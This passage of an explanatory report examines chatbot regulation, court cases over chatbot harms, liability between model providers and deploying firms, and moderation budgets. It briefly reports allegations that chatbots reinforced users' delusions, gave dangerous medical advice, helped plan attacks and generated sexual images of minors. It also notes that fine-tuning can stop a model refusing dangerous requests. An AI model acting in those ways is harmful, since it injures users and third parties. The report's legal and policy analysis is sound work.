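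The European Union's text lists possible safeguards, including clean training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use, abuse detection and a way to report bad images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A firm with an image editor therefore needs test results as well as filters. The ban applies to systems, so a firm that offers the editor under its own name can't avoid responsibility just because it rents the model.

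Testing for this is legally risky because a tester who succeeds may have created illegal material. The Omnibus allows red-teaming for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence. A firm should get legal advice in each country before anyone tries such testing, and should instead test whether the product refuses harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a request to undress a cartoon character.

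### Official estimates of the cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment gives the best-known official estimate of what the AI Act costs companies. It assumed a high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. These additions total 5% to 9% of the system's cost. A company using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

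These figures are a poor guide for a large chatbot. The Commission made them before ChatGPT existed, for high-risk systems only, and the final Act differs from the Commission's proposal. At an assumed €32 an hour, the allowance for oversight pays for three to five hours a week, while the full review queue in the running example takes 197 hours a day. The firm chooses to do much of that review, so the comparison mainly shows that the Commission had a much smaller operation in mind.

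The Commission also says its wider package of digital reforms will save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That package also changes the rules on personal data, cookies and data sharing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), so the figure does not show how much the AI changes save.

Storing records is cheap. If each exchange takes up 3 kilobytes, the firm's assistant produces 3 gigabytes a day, or about 550 gigabytes in six months. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all 550 gigabytes costs about $11 a month. Most of the expense is the time staff spend writing and updating risk assessments and answering regulators.

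Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit the records a firm keeps. The AI Office can take action against a firm for five years after a breach ends, but the firm can keep its test results, filter settings and decisions for that long without keeping every user's conversations.

### Duties and records in the running example

The table assumes that the firm offers its assistant under its own name in the EU, the UK and the US, that the assistant can also create images, and that its model is among the most capable. Where the law doesn't name a particular record, the one in the last two columns is a suggestion.

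| Duty | Who has it | Model provider's records | Deploying firm's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform firms that build on it (EU) | Model provider | Technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | A copy of what the provider supplied |
| Test for severe risks and report incidents (EU, California, and New York from 2027) | Model provider | Test results, published safety framework and incident reports | Any incident it passed to the provider, with the date |
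| Tell users they are dealing with AI (EU, and New York for companion chatbots) | Deploying firm | None | Dated copies of the notice in each language |
| Mark generated content and make it detectable (EU) | Deploying firm, usually with the provider's tools | A description of its marks and detector | Tests showing that the marks survive in the product |
| Prevent intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material (EU) | Deploying firm for its product, model provider for its own apps | Safety tests of the model and its apps | Test results, filter settings, reports of misuse and what the firm did about them |
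| Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content (UK, if users can share content or search the web) | Deploying firm | None for this product | The written risk assessment, the measures taken and complaints |
| Remove intimate images within 48 hours (US, if the service is mainly a forum for users' content) | Deploying firm | None for this product | When each request arrived, when the image came down and which copies the firm found |
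| Follow a suicide protocol (New York and California, if the assistant counts as a companion) | Deploying firm | None for this product | The protocol and the number of crisis referrals |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses (EU, from December 2027, if the firm adds one) | Both | The written agreement and the information it gave the firm | Risk assessments, evidence of human oversight and at least six months of logs |

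## Who pays when an output causes harm

Regulatory fines go to governments, so a person harmed by a chatbot usually has to sue for compensation. Whom that person can sue is a separate question from how the deploying firm and the model provider share the loss. For example, a court could order the provider to pay the victim in full, and the provider could then recover the money from the deploying firm under their contract.

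### The airline that answered for its chatbot

The best-known ruling against a deploying firm involved a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but its answer linked to a page that excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused the discount.

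In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, such a claim must show that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

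A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms it never produced, so a firm with a clear disclaimer might do better. But the reasoning would apply easily to other companies. The tribunal did not ask who had built the chatbot, because Moffatt had dealt with Air Canada.

### Suing the supplier

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a language model at Google before leaving to start the company. Google later supplied it with computing power, licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

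In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed, including two theories against Google:

- *Component maker.* A supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.
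- *Aiding and abetting.* This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's own staff had studied the dangers of the original model, and that Google had tailored its services to the company.

Google replied that it was a separate company. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google also said that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

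The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. The judge treated it as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design faults included missing age checks, no way to report problems and characters that imitated human hesitation. A firm that deploys a chatbot controls most of these features, even if another company supplies the model. The judge was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, so the free-speech argument did not end the case.

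At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

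The component theory may be easier to use against an ordinary model provider than it was against Google, because nobody could dispute that the provider supplied the model. Aiding and abetting would be harder to prove, because the judge distinguished Google's tailored services from services that anyone can use, and most deploying firms rent a standard model. The judge also cited a case in which designing car seats with the car's manufacturer did not by itself make a company responsible for how the seats fitted into the car.

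### The suits against OpenAI

Bond reports that people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies before September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them involving ChatGPT. The ChatGPT cases show which legal theories plaintiffs find promising, but they cannot settle how courts would divide responsibility between two firms, because OpenAI both makes the model and runs the product.

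The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, for not warning the police about the shooter, and of aiding and abetting the attack. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the latest suits, saying it had walked out of mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*), and the province has since sued too.

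On 7 December, OpenAI told the court that it had no duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny quotes its argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court imposed that duty on therapists in the 1976 *Tarasoff* case. A therapist knows a patient far better than OpenAI knows a user, which supports OpenAI's argument. But OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages and banned the account, so OpenAI knew more than a company that merely stores text. The court has not yet ruled on the argument, and its latest decision concerned only the release of the chat logs.

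OpenAI makes a similar defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, also disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence under the First Amendment (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

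In a comparable case, New York's highest court recently held that social media companies were not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The ruling is of limited help to OpenAI, because social media services mainly carry other people's posts, while the plaintiffs against OpenAI complain about what ChatGPT itself wrote.

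Cases may be easier to win when the harm did not involve a crime by a third party. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. He does not have to show that OpenAI should have predicted such a crime, though he still has to prove that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

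State governments rely on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and marketed the product as safe, including for children. On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI responds that its protections for young users lead the industry and that "no system can be perfect". The cases are at an early stage.

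A state bringing this kind of claim can usually focus on whether the company misled the public, without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. This approach has already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same laws cover a deploying firm's advertising. If the firm in the running example promises parents that its assistant is safe because the provider said so, the firm is still responsible for that promise.

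### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing Facebook over a user's post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

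AI companies can argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Writing in the Daily Journal, the lawyer Krista Baughman answers that this argument should fail if the false statement never existed before the chatbot produced it. People also build sentences from words they have read, and that does not protect them from defamation claims. Baughman's firm represents a plaintiff suing Google, but Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also does not think it protects chatbots.

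Companies have been reluctant to test whether Section 230 protects them from liability for chatbot output. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company chose not to invoke Section 230 and won on ordinary defamation grounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win on other grounds. Robby Starbuck, the activist whom Baughman's firm represents, got further than the radio host. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let his suit over false accusations by Google's chatbot proceed, also relying on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

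The clearest test may come from a lawsuit against xAI by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are becoming reluctant to apply Section 230's protection to generative AI at the start of a case.

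Who pays probably depends on how much the model adds. The company has a fair argument that somebody else provided the information if its assistant copies a sentence from a web page, but a very weak one if the assistant invents a crime. Summaries fall in between. A German court considered a case in which Google's AI search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. German law is different, but the court drew a similar distinction. It treated the summary as Google's own content, partly because none of the linked sources contained the false connections, according to an account on Techdirt.

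A deploying firm can argue that the model provider is the "other" party that created the text, an argument the provider itself cannot make. But a firm that wrote the assistant's instructions and chose its documents helped to develop the answer, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument.

Even a successful Section 230 defence has become more expensive. In August 2026, a federal appeals court covering California and other western states ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects the defence. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long lawsuits before they can win. A small firm may settle a case it would have won to avoid that expense.

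### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is replacing its 1985 rules on defective products with a directive that expressly covers software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

The firm in the running example counts as the manufacturer of its assistant, because it develops the product and sells it under its own name. The model provider can be liable too, because the directive also covers makers of defective components, including digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that the assistant reaches over the internet seems to fit that definition. If both companies are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, and neither can use its terms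 and conditions to escape liability.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone in Moffatt's position in Europe would have to rely on national contract or consumer law. It also does not cover defamation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves such claims to each country's law.

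It is unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble excludes information from what counts as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company can argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. The injured person can reply that the defect was in the software that produced them, much as the court in Garcia separated an app's design from its characters' words. The injured person probably has the better argument if the same fault appears in many conversations.

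In these cases, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The company's test results could show that it knew about a fault, but it could lose the case by withholding them.

### What the contracts cover

After one company has paid the injured person, its contract with the other company usually determines whether it can recover any of the money. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from the customer's own application. In the running example, the deploying firm could therefore have to pay if a user sued OpenAI over the assistant.

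The providers' promises to their customers are much narrower. The table describes standard terms they published by 2025, and a firm should check these against its own contract.

| Supplier | Claims it covers | If the customer turns filters off | Evidence of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property, including outputs from its API | Cover lapses if the customer disabled or did not use a relevant safety feature | Not required |
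| Anthropic | Copyright, patents, trade secrets and trademarks | No specific condition, but no cover for prohibited uses or for claims that arise from the customer's changes | Not required |
| Google Cloud | Intellectual property, in training data and outputs | Cover lapses if the customer disables or ignores filters or source citations | Not required |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI's models on its cloud | Intellectual property in outputs | The customer has to keep specified filters on | Required |

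These indemnities mostly matter for copyright, and none of them covers an injury, a suicide, a false accusation or a wrong refund promise. Microsoft's testing condition also concerns only copied material. The customer has to test whether its product reproduces other people's work, for example by red-teaming, then keep the report and hand it over if someone sues. A firm that tests its medical advice thoroughly but doesn't test for copying could lose its copyright cover, and would still have no cover for medical claims.

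Suing the provider for supplying a bad model is unlikely to make up for a narrow indemnity. OpenAI supplies its services largely "as is", and both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the firm paid $700,000 in that time and a court orders it to pay an injured user $10 million. Even if the firm proved that the provider broke the contract, it would normally recover at most 7% of its loss.

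Liability caps often exclude indemnities. If so, the firm's indemnity to the provider is unlimited, even though the provider's liability for a dangerous model is capped. A firm with any bargaining power should try to change this first, for example by capping its own indemnity or excluding faults that also appear in the unmodified model.

### Insurance

A firm's existing insurance may not cover the remaining risk. General liability policies normally cover injuries to customers, but insurers can now add clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has made such clauses available since January 2026, and Claims Journal reported in July that interest in AI exclusions was growing. Professional liability policies may cover bad advice, but they often exclude physical injury. Neither policy might therefore cover an injury caused by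 a dangerous medical answer, so the firm should ask its broker about that exact case in writing.

Insurers are cautious partly because AI losses may all occur at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, but a fault in one popular AI model could harm the customers of thousands of firms on the same day.

Some specialist insurers tie their cover to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links it to a standard that requires repeated testing by outsiders. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system first and can then cover losses if it performs worse than expected. That condition matters to buyers because the policy might not cover a fault that was present from the start, such as a chatbot that had always given wrong information about bereavement fares.

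The saving on insurance premiums will seldom cover the cost of a red-team exercise. Suppose the firm has a 0.5% chance each year of a $10 million claim, so its expected annual loss is $50,000. If good test results convince the insurer that the chance is 0.3%, the expected loss falls to $30,000, and the premium might fall by a similar $20,000. The exercise planned earlier cost at least $50,000. Testing still makes sense, because it also prevents harm and losses that no policy covers.

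### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Contracts show who pays now. A well-known argument about who should pay comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. A precaution is worth taking when

c < Δp × L

where c is its cost, Δp is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the loss if the harm happens. If either of two companies could take an equally effective precaution, the one with the lower c should be liable, because it then has a reason to act and society spends the least on prevention.

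In theory, companies could reach this result by bargaining, whatever the law was. If the provider could prevent a harm for $200 and the firm for $20,000, a liable firm would pay the provider to do it. In practice, most firms accept standard terms, so it matters whom the law makes liable by default. The three failures below test the argument with invented figures.

Suppose a firm's assistant answers 2,000 refund questions a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and one in 20 of the wrong answers leads to a $500 claim. That makes one claim a day, or about $180,000 a year. The firm can prevent most of these claims by replacing generated answers about refunds with a fixed text, which might cost $5,000. The provider does not know the firm's refund policy and could not fix the problem at any reasonable price. The firm should pay, as Air Canada did, and standard contracts already require it to.

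Suppose a model's advice to combine two medicines that are unsafe together gets past the provider's safeguards and appears in every product built on the model. Retraining costs the provider $1 million, or $200 per firm if 5,000 firms use the model. A firm's own filter costs $13,000 to $26,000 a year at the prices given earlier and might still miss the error. The provider can clearly prevent the harm at lower cost, but under standard contracts the deploying firm bears most of the loss.

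The answer changes if the firm sold the assistant as a medication adviser, or switched off a filter that would have caught the reply. In either case, the firm created much of the risk and could have reduced it by having a pharmacist test the product for two days. Both companies could have prevented the harm, so a court should divide the loss between them. If the provider bore the whole loss, the firm would have little reason to hire the pharmacist.

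Suppose the firm fine-tunes the model on its own customer-service conversations, and the model becomes so compliant that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The firm chose the examples and can repeat its stored tests for about $130, so it should normally pay for the harm. The provider should share the loss if it knew that fine-tuning often weakened refusals and did not warn customers, or if its own safety check should have caught the change.

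The outcome would be similar under the EU directive, but the legal reasoning differs. The firm is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product, and a component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from that product's design. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a paid feature would find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

The argument is hardest to apply when nobody can tell which company caused the failure. To find out, the firm can run the same prompt on the original model, the fine-tuned model and the full product. If only the last two fail, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. The firm should save the exact model version and its own instructions for every release, because it can't run this comparison once the provider withdraws the model.

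### Provider liability or deploying-firm liability

There are arguments for making providers liable besides the cost of retraining. Providers know what went into the model, and they are more likely to have the money to pay damages. If a start-up with $200,000 owes an injured user $10 million, the user gets almost nothing, and the start-up had little reason to prevent a loss it could never have paid. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold chatbot companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause.

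Deploying firms decide whether a general model will write jokes or advise patients, and they earn money from that decision. A provider that had to pay for every customer's mistakes would raise its prices for careful and careless firms alike, or refuse to serve hospitals and schools. The burden would be heaviest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot see how people use their models or withdraw them after release. An injured person can also identify the company whose product they used more easily than the supplier of the underlying model.

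On balance, an injured person should be able to claim from either the model provider or the deploying firm, as the EU directive allows, because a user should not have to work out which part of a product failed. The two companies should divide the loss according to what each could have prevented. Current contracts are reasonable for refund promises and most fine-tuning, but they are too generous to providers when a fault in the unmodified model injures someone. A deploying firm that cannot negotiate better terms should treat that risk as part of the model's price, and compare it with what another provider or an insurer would charge to take it on.

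## A worked annual budget

The figures from the earlier sections are enough to estimate what the firm in the running example would spend on moderation and testing in a year. In the table, "measured" figures come from researchers' tests, "quoted" figures are ones that a company, survey or job advert published, and "assumed" figures are invented for the example. Because every line depends on at least one assumption, the totals are illustrative.

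| Item | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on every message and reply | $13,000 | $26,000 | $527,000 | Measured speeds and costs, assumed chip price and traffic |
| Second check on flagged exchanges | $1,400 | $1,400 | $0 | Measured cost, assumed accuracy |
| Front-line review, audits and appeals | $560,000 | $920,000 | $3,900,000 | Quoted wage (low and middle), assumed workload and overheads |
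| Specialists for escalated cases | $300,000 | $600,000 | $2,080,000 | Assumed, with a quoted salary in the high case |
| Policy and engineering staff | $352,000 | $704,000 | $1,056,000 | Assumed |
| Red-teaming by employees, and automated tests | $52,000 | $67,000 | $180,000 | Assumed day rates, measured cost per automated attempt |
| Outside testing | $0 | $72,000 | $160,000 | Assumed |
| Record-keeping | $44,000 | $88,000 | $176,000 | Assumed |
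| Insurance | $45,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$1.37 million** | **$2.55 million** | **$8.38 million** | |

In the middle case, the firm runs Qwen3Guard-8B on two rented chips, with an assumed false-positive rate of 0.3%. GPT-5.2 rechecks the 3,947 exchanges flagged each day and leaves about 1,200 for people to review. The firm needs 18 front-line reviewers for these, plus two people for audits and samples of unflagged exchanges and three for appeals. Each person costs $40,000 a year: $31,200 in wages at $15 an hour and an assumed $8,800 for payroll taxes, equipment and supervision.

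Six specialists cost $100,000 each, and two policy writers and two engineers cost $176,000 each. The firm runs one full red-team exercise a year, retests after four smaller updates, buys security testing from an outside supplier and reruns its stored tests every week. Record-keeping takes half of one employee's time, plus about $130 a year for storage. The $75,000 insurance premium consists of the $50,000 expected loss from the previous section and $25,000 for the insurer.

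The low case assumes that software settles all but 658 cases a day, that half as many cases need a specialist, and that employees run the only red-team exercise. In the high case, the firm pays for GPT-5.2 to check everything but does not let software dismiss flags, so 58 front-line reviewers, who cost $60,000 each, read all 3,947 flagged cases a day. The high case also includes 11 specialists, enough to keep two on duty at all times. Each earns $189,000, the bottom of the range in OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* (2026), an advert for a job in San Francisco that pays up to $280,000 plus equity.

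The middle total is about 0.7 cents per exchange. It is more than three times the $700,000 assumed in the previous section for the model itself, so a firm that budgets only for the model could badly underestimate its costs. Reviewers and specialists account for 60% of the total, and the two automated checks for about 1%.

### What moves the total most

Each row below changes one assumption in the middle case. The rows that change review assumptions count only front-line staff, so they slightly understate the effect of a longer queue.

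| Change | Effect on the annual total |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 0.3% | −$120,000 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | +$400,000 |
| False-positive rate of 6.9% | +$3.9 million |
| No second check before human review | +$1.6 million |
| One minute per review instead of three | −$480,000 |
| Five minutes per review | +$480,000 |
| Separate reviewers for ten other languages | +$720,000 |
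| Twelve small updates a year instead of four | +$115,000 |
| Images in 10% of exchanges | +$320,000 |
| Video in 1% of exchanges | +$290,000 |

A very poor filter raises the budget the most. With a reasonably good filter, the second check removes most false alarms, so the time per review and the number of languages affect the budget more than the choice of filter does. Without that check, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 1% would add 102 reviewers and about $4.1 million.

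The second check is by far the best value in the budget. It costs $1,400 a year and reduces the number of reviewers needed by 40. Even if it cleared only half of the false alarms rather than 90%, the firm would need 35 front-line reviewers, compared with 58 without the check, a saving of $920,000. But the check also wrongly dismisses about 48 harmful exchanges a day.

The language estimate assumes that 20 people read only the ten smaller languages. If they also read English, they could handle the whole queue, and the extra cost would fall from $720,000 to $80,000.

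The number of releases has a fairly small effect on the budget. Each extra retest costs about $14,000, and giving all four updates a full exercise instead of a retest would add $240,000. Cutting tests is therefore a poor way to save money, particularly since a fault that reaches users also creates work for reviewers.

The image estimate assumes that the filter costs 25 cents per 1,000 images (Hive's price in 2022) and has a 1% false-positive rate, with no second check. Reviewers need one minute per image, and the new feature needs its own red-team exercise. Filtering accounts for $9,000 of the $320,000.

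Video costs nearly as much for a tenth as many items. The estimate assumes that clips last 20 seconds and are checked at one frame per second, that 5% of harmless clips are wrongly flagged, and that each review takes two minutes.

### When a better filter pays for itself

A front-line reviewer reviews 120 cases in a shift, or about 69 a day averaged over the year, including days off. At $40,000 per reviewer, each case costs about $1.60 to review, so one extra case every day costs $583 a year. The $1.60 is higher than the $1 given earlier for a three-minute review because it includes paid leave and overheads.

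Ministral 3B is the cheapest of the best output filters that Waibl and colleagues tested. It would cost about $5,100 a year in the example, but it wrongly flags 6.9% of harmless replies. Replacing it with Qwen3Guard-8B would add about $26,000 a year, even at that filter's unbatched price. If the switch cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%, about 6,600 fewer cases a day would reach human reviewers after the second check, saving $3.8 million a year.

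Reducing false alarms further would save much less. In the middle case, reviewers read only about 300 false alarms a day, at a cost of roughly $175,000 a year. Running GPT-5.2 on all traffic would cost $501,000 more than Qwen3Guard-8B, so even eliminating every false alarm would not cover the difference. GPT-5.2 might still be worth buying if it caught more serious harm.

PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that AI moderation at scale is not necessarily cheaper than human review, but its examples are weak support because they concern Microsoft's and Uber's spending on AI tools for their own staff. In this budget, an AI reviewer would cost as much as a human reviewer only if it used about 1,700 times as much computing as a GPT-5.2 check. An agent that investigates whole accounts could use that much, but one that rereads a flagged reply is very unlikely to.

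PwC also expects routine review to shrink while specialist work grows, so a firm that cuts its front-line team should not expect its specialist costs to fall too. Raising the cost of each of the six specialists from $100,000 to $189,000 would add $534,000, more than lengthening each review from three minutes to five would add.

### Smaller and larger companies

The average cost per exchange is

F / N + v

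where F is the annual cost that does not depend on traffic, N is the number of exchanges a year and v is the cost that each exchange adds. In the middle case, policy and engineering staff, testing and record-keeping make up F, which is $931,000. The rest works out at a v of 0.44 cents.

A firm with a hundredth of the traffic handles 10,000 exchanges a day. If it kept the same fixed team, each exchange would cost about 26 cents, or 37 times as much as in the example. No sensible firm would do that, so here is a smaller budget, again with assumed figures:

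| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as a filter, rented per use | $600 |
| One reviewer | $40,000 |
| An outside specialist on call | $20,000 |
| Half an employee for policy and engineering | $88,000 |
| One full red-team exercise by employees | $50,000 |
| A tenth of an employee for record-keeping | $18,000 |
| Insurance | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$227,000** |

This is still about 6 cents per exchange, nearly nine times the larger firm's cost. Only about 12 cases a day would need a person to read them, roughly $7,000 of work a year, so the reviewer should spend most of the day on something else, such as customer support. The firm should also rent its filter, because its own chip would cost $13,000 a year even when idle.

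The red-team exercise is the hardest cost to reduce, because a product with ten languages and a refund feature needs the same tests whether it has a thousand users or a million. A small firm can save more by launching in two languages and leaving refunds to its staff than by having testers work faster.

Suppose a large provider moderates 100 million exchanges a day for 100 customers the size of the example firm. Even if its fixed costs are ten times as high, they come to $93,000 per customer, compared with $931,000 for a firm on its own. Its filters also become cheaper to run, because messages arrive fast enough to fill large batches. But the average cost falls only from 0.70 to about 0.47 cents per exchange, since people still have to review the same share of the traffic.

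The provider's larger advantage is that it can afford to develop better software. If a $5 million project halved the front-line queue, the provider would save about $35 million a year and recover its money in less than two months. The example firm would save $360,000 a year and take about 14 years to recover the $5 million. This is a good reason for providers to develop filters and for deploying firms to buy them.

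Large companies also have work that barely appears in the example's budget. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for user data other than conversation content, in addition to the content and emergency requests mentioned earlier. It also has a team that covers its most urgent safety cases around the clock, according to another of its job adverts, *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, and the example's six specialists could barely provide the same cover.

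### What companies disclose

Public figures for moderation spending come mostly from social media. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported that the total covered the period since the 2016 US election. That is about $2.7 billion a year. Facebook then had 40,000 people working on safety and security, including outside moderators, up from more than 35,000 in October 2019. The company did not give enough detail to calculate a cost per moderator, and security covers much more than moderation.

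TikTok says it spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety, according to Asia Business Daily's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025). The regional audiences listed in Social Media Today's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026) add up to about 1.1 billion people, which works out to roughly $1.80 per user. If the example firm had one million monthly users, its middle budget would be $2.55 per user, close to TikTok's figure. But if the firm's million exchanges a day came from only 200,000 users, it would be spending almost $13 on each.

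Headcounts are also hard to compare. TikTok's *Digital Services Act update* (2023) claimed that over 40,000 people worldwide worked to keep the service safe. In a report to California covering the second half of 2025, TikTok mentioned only "thousands" of trust and safety professionals. The later wording is too vague to show how much the number has changed, and the two descriptions may not cover the same jobs.

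The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation staff, which provides more precise figures. TikTok reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU in August 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. It has 189 million monthly users there, or about 50,000 per moderator. At that ratio, the example firm would need 20 moderators for a million users and four for 200,000, although its queue would be the same length in both cases.

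Some of TikTok's moderation work moved elsewhere, as Israel reported, so the drop in its moderator count also does not measure how much work AI has taken over. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 5.9% of them with some human involvement. That is about 1,600 removals with human involvement per remaining moderator in six months, or 13 per working day. Removals do not measure moderators' full workload, because they also review posts they leave up.

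OpenAI's own reports on ChatGPT may eventually be a better guide. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data on ChatGPT and several other products, and warns that the data may not be comparable across services. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account, that can count as two actions, and warnings to users appear in the category for suspensions. Dividing the number of actions by the number of moderators would therefore overestimate how many cases each person handles.

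On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, have it independently audited and give outsiders access to data. OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of that function in the EU. Services of this size must publish moderation data twice a year instead of once, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). To make those reports useful for budgeting, OpenAI would also have to publish how many exchanges its filters flag, how many of the flagged exchanges people review and how long each review takes.
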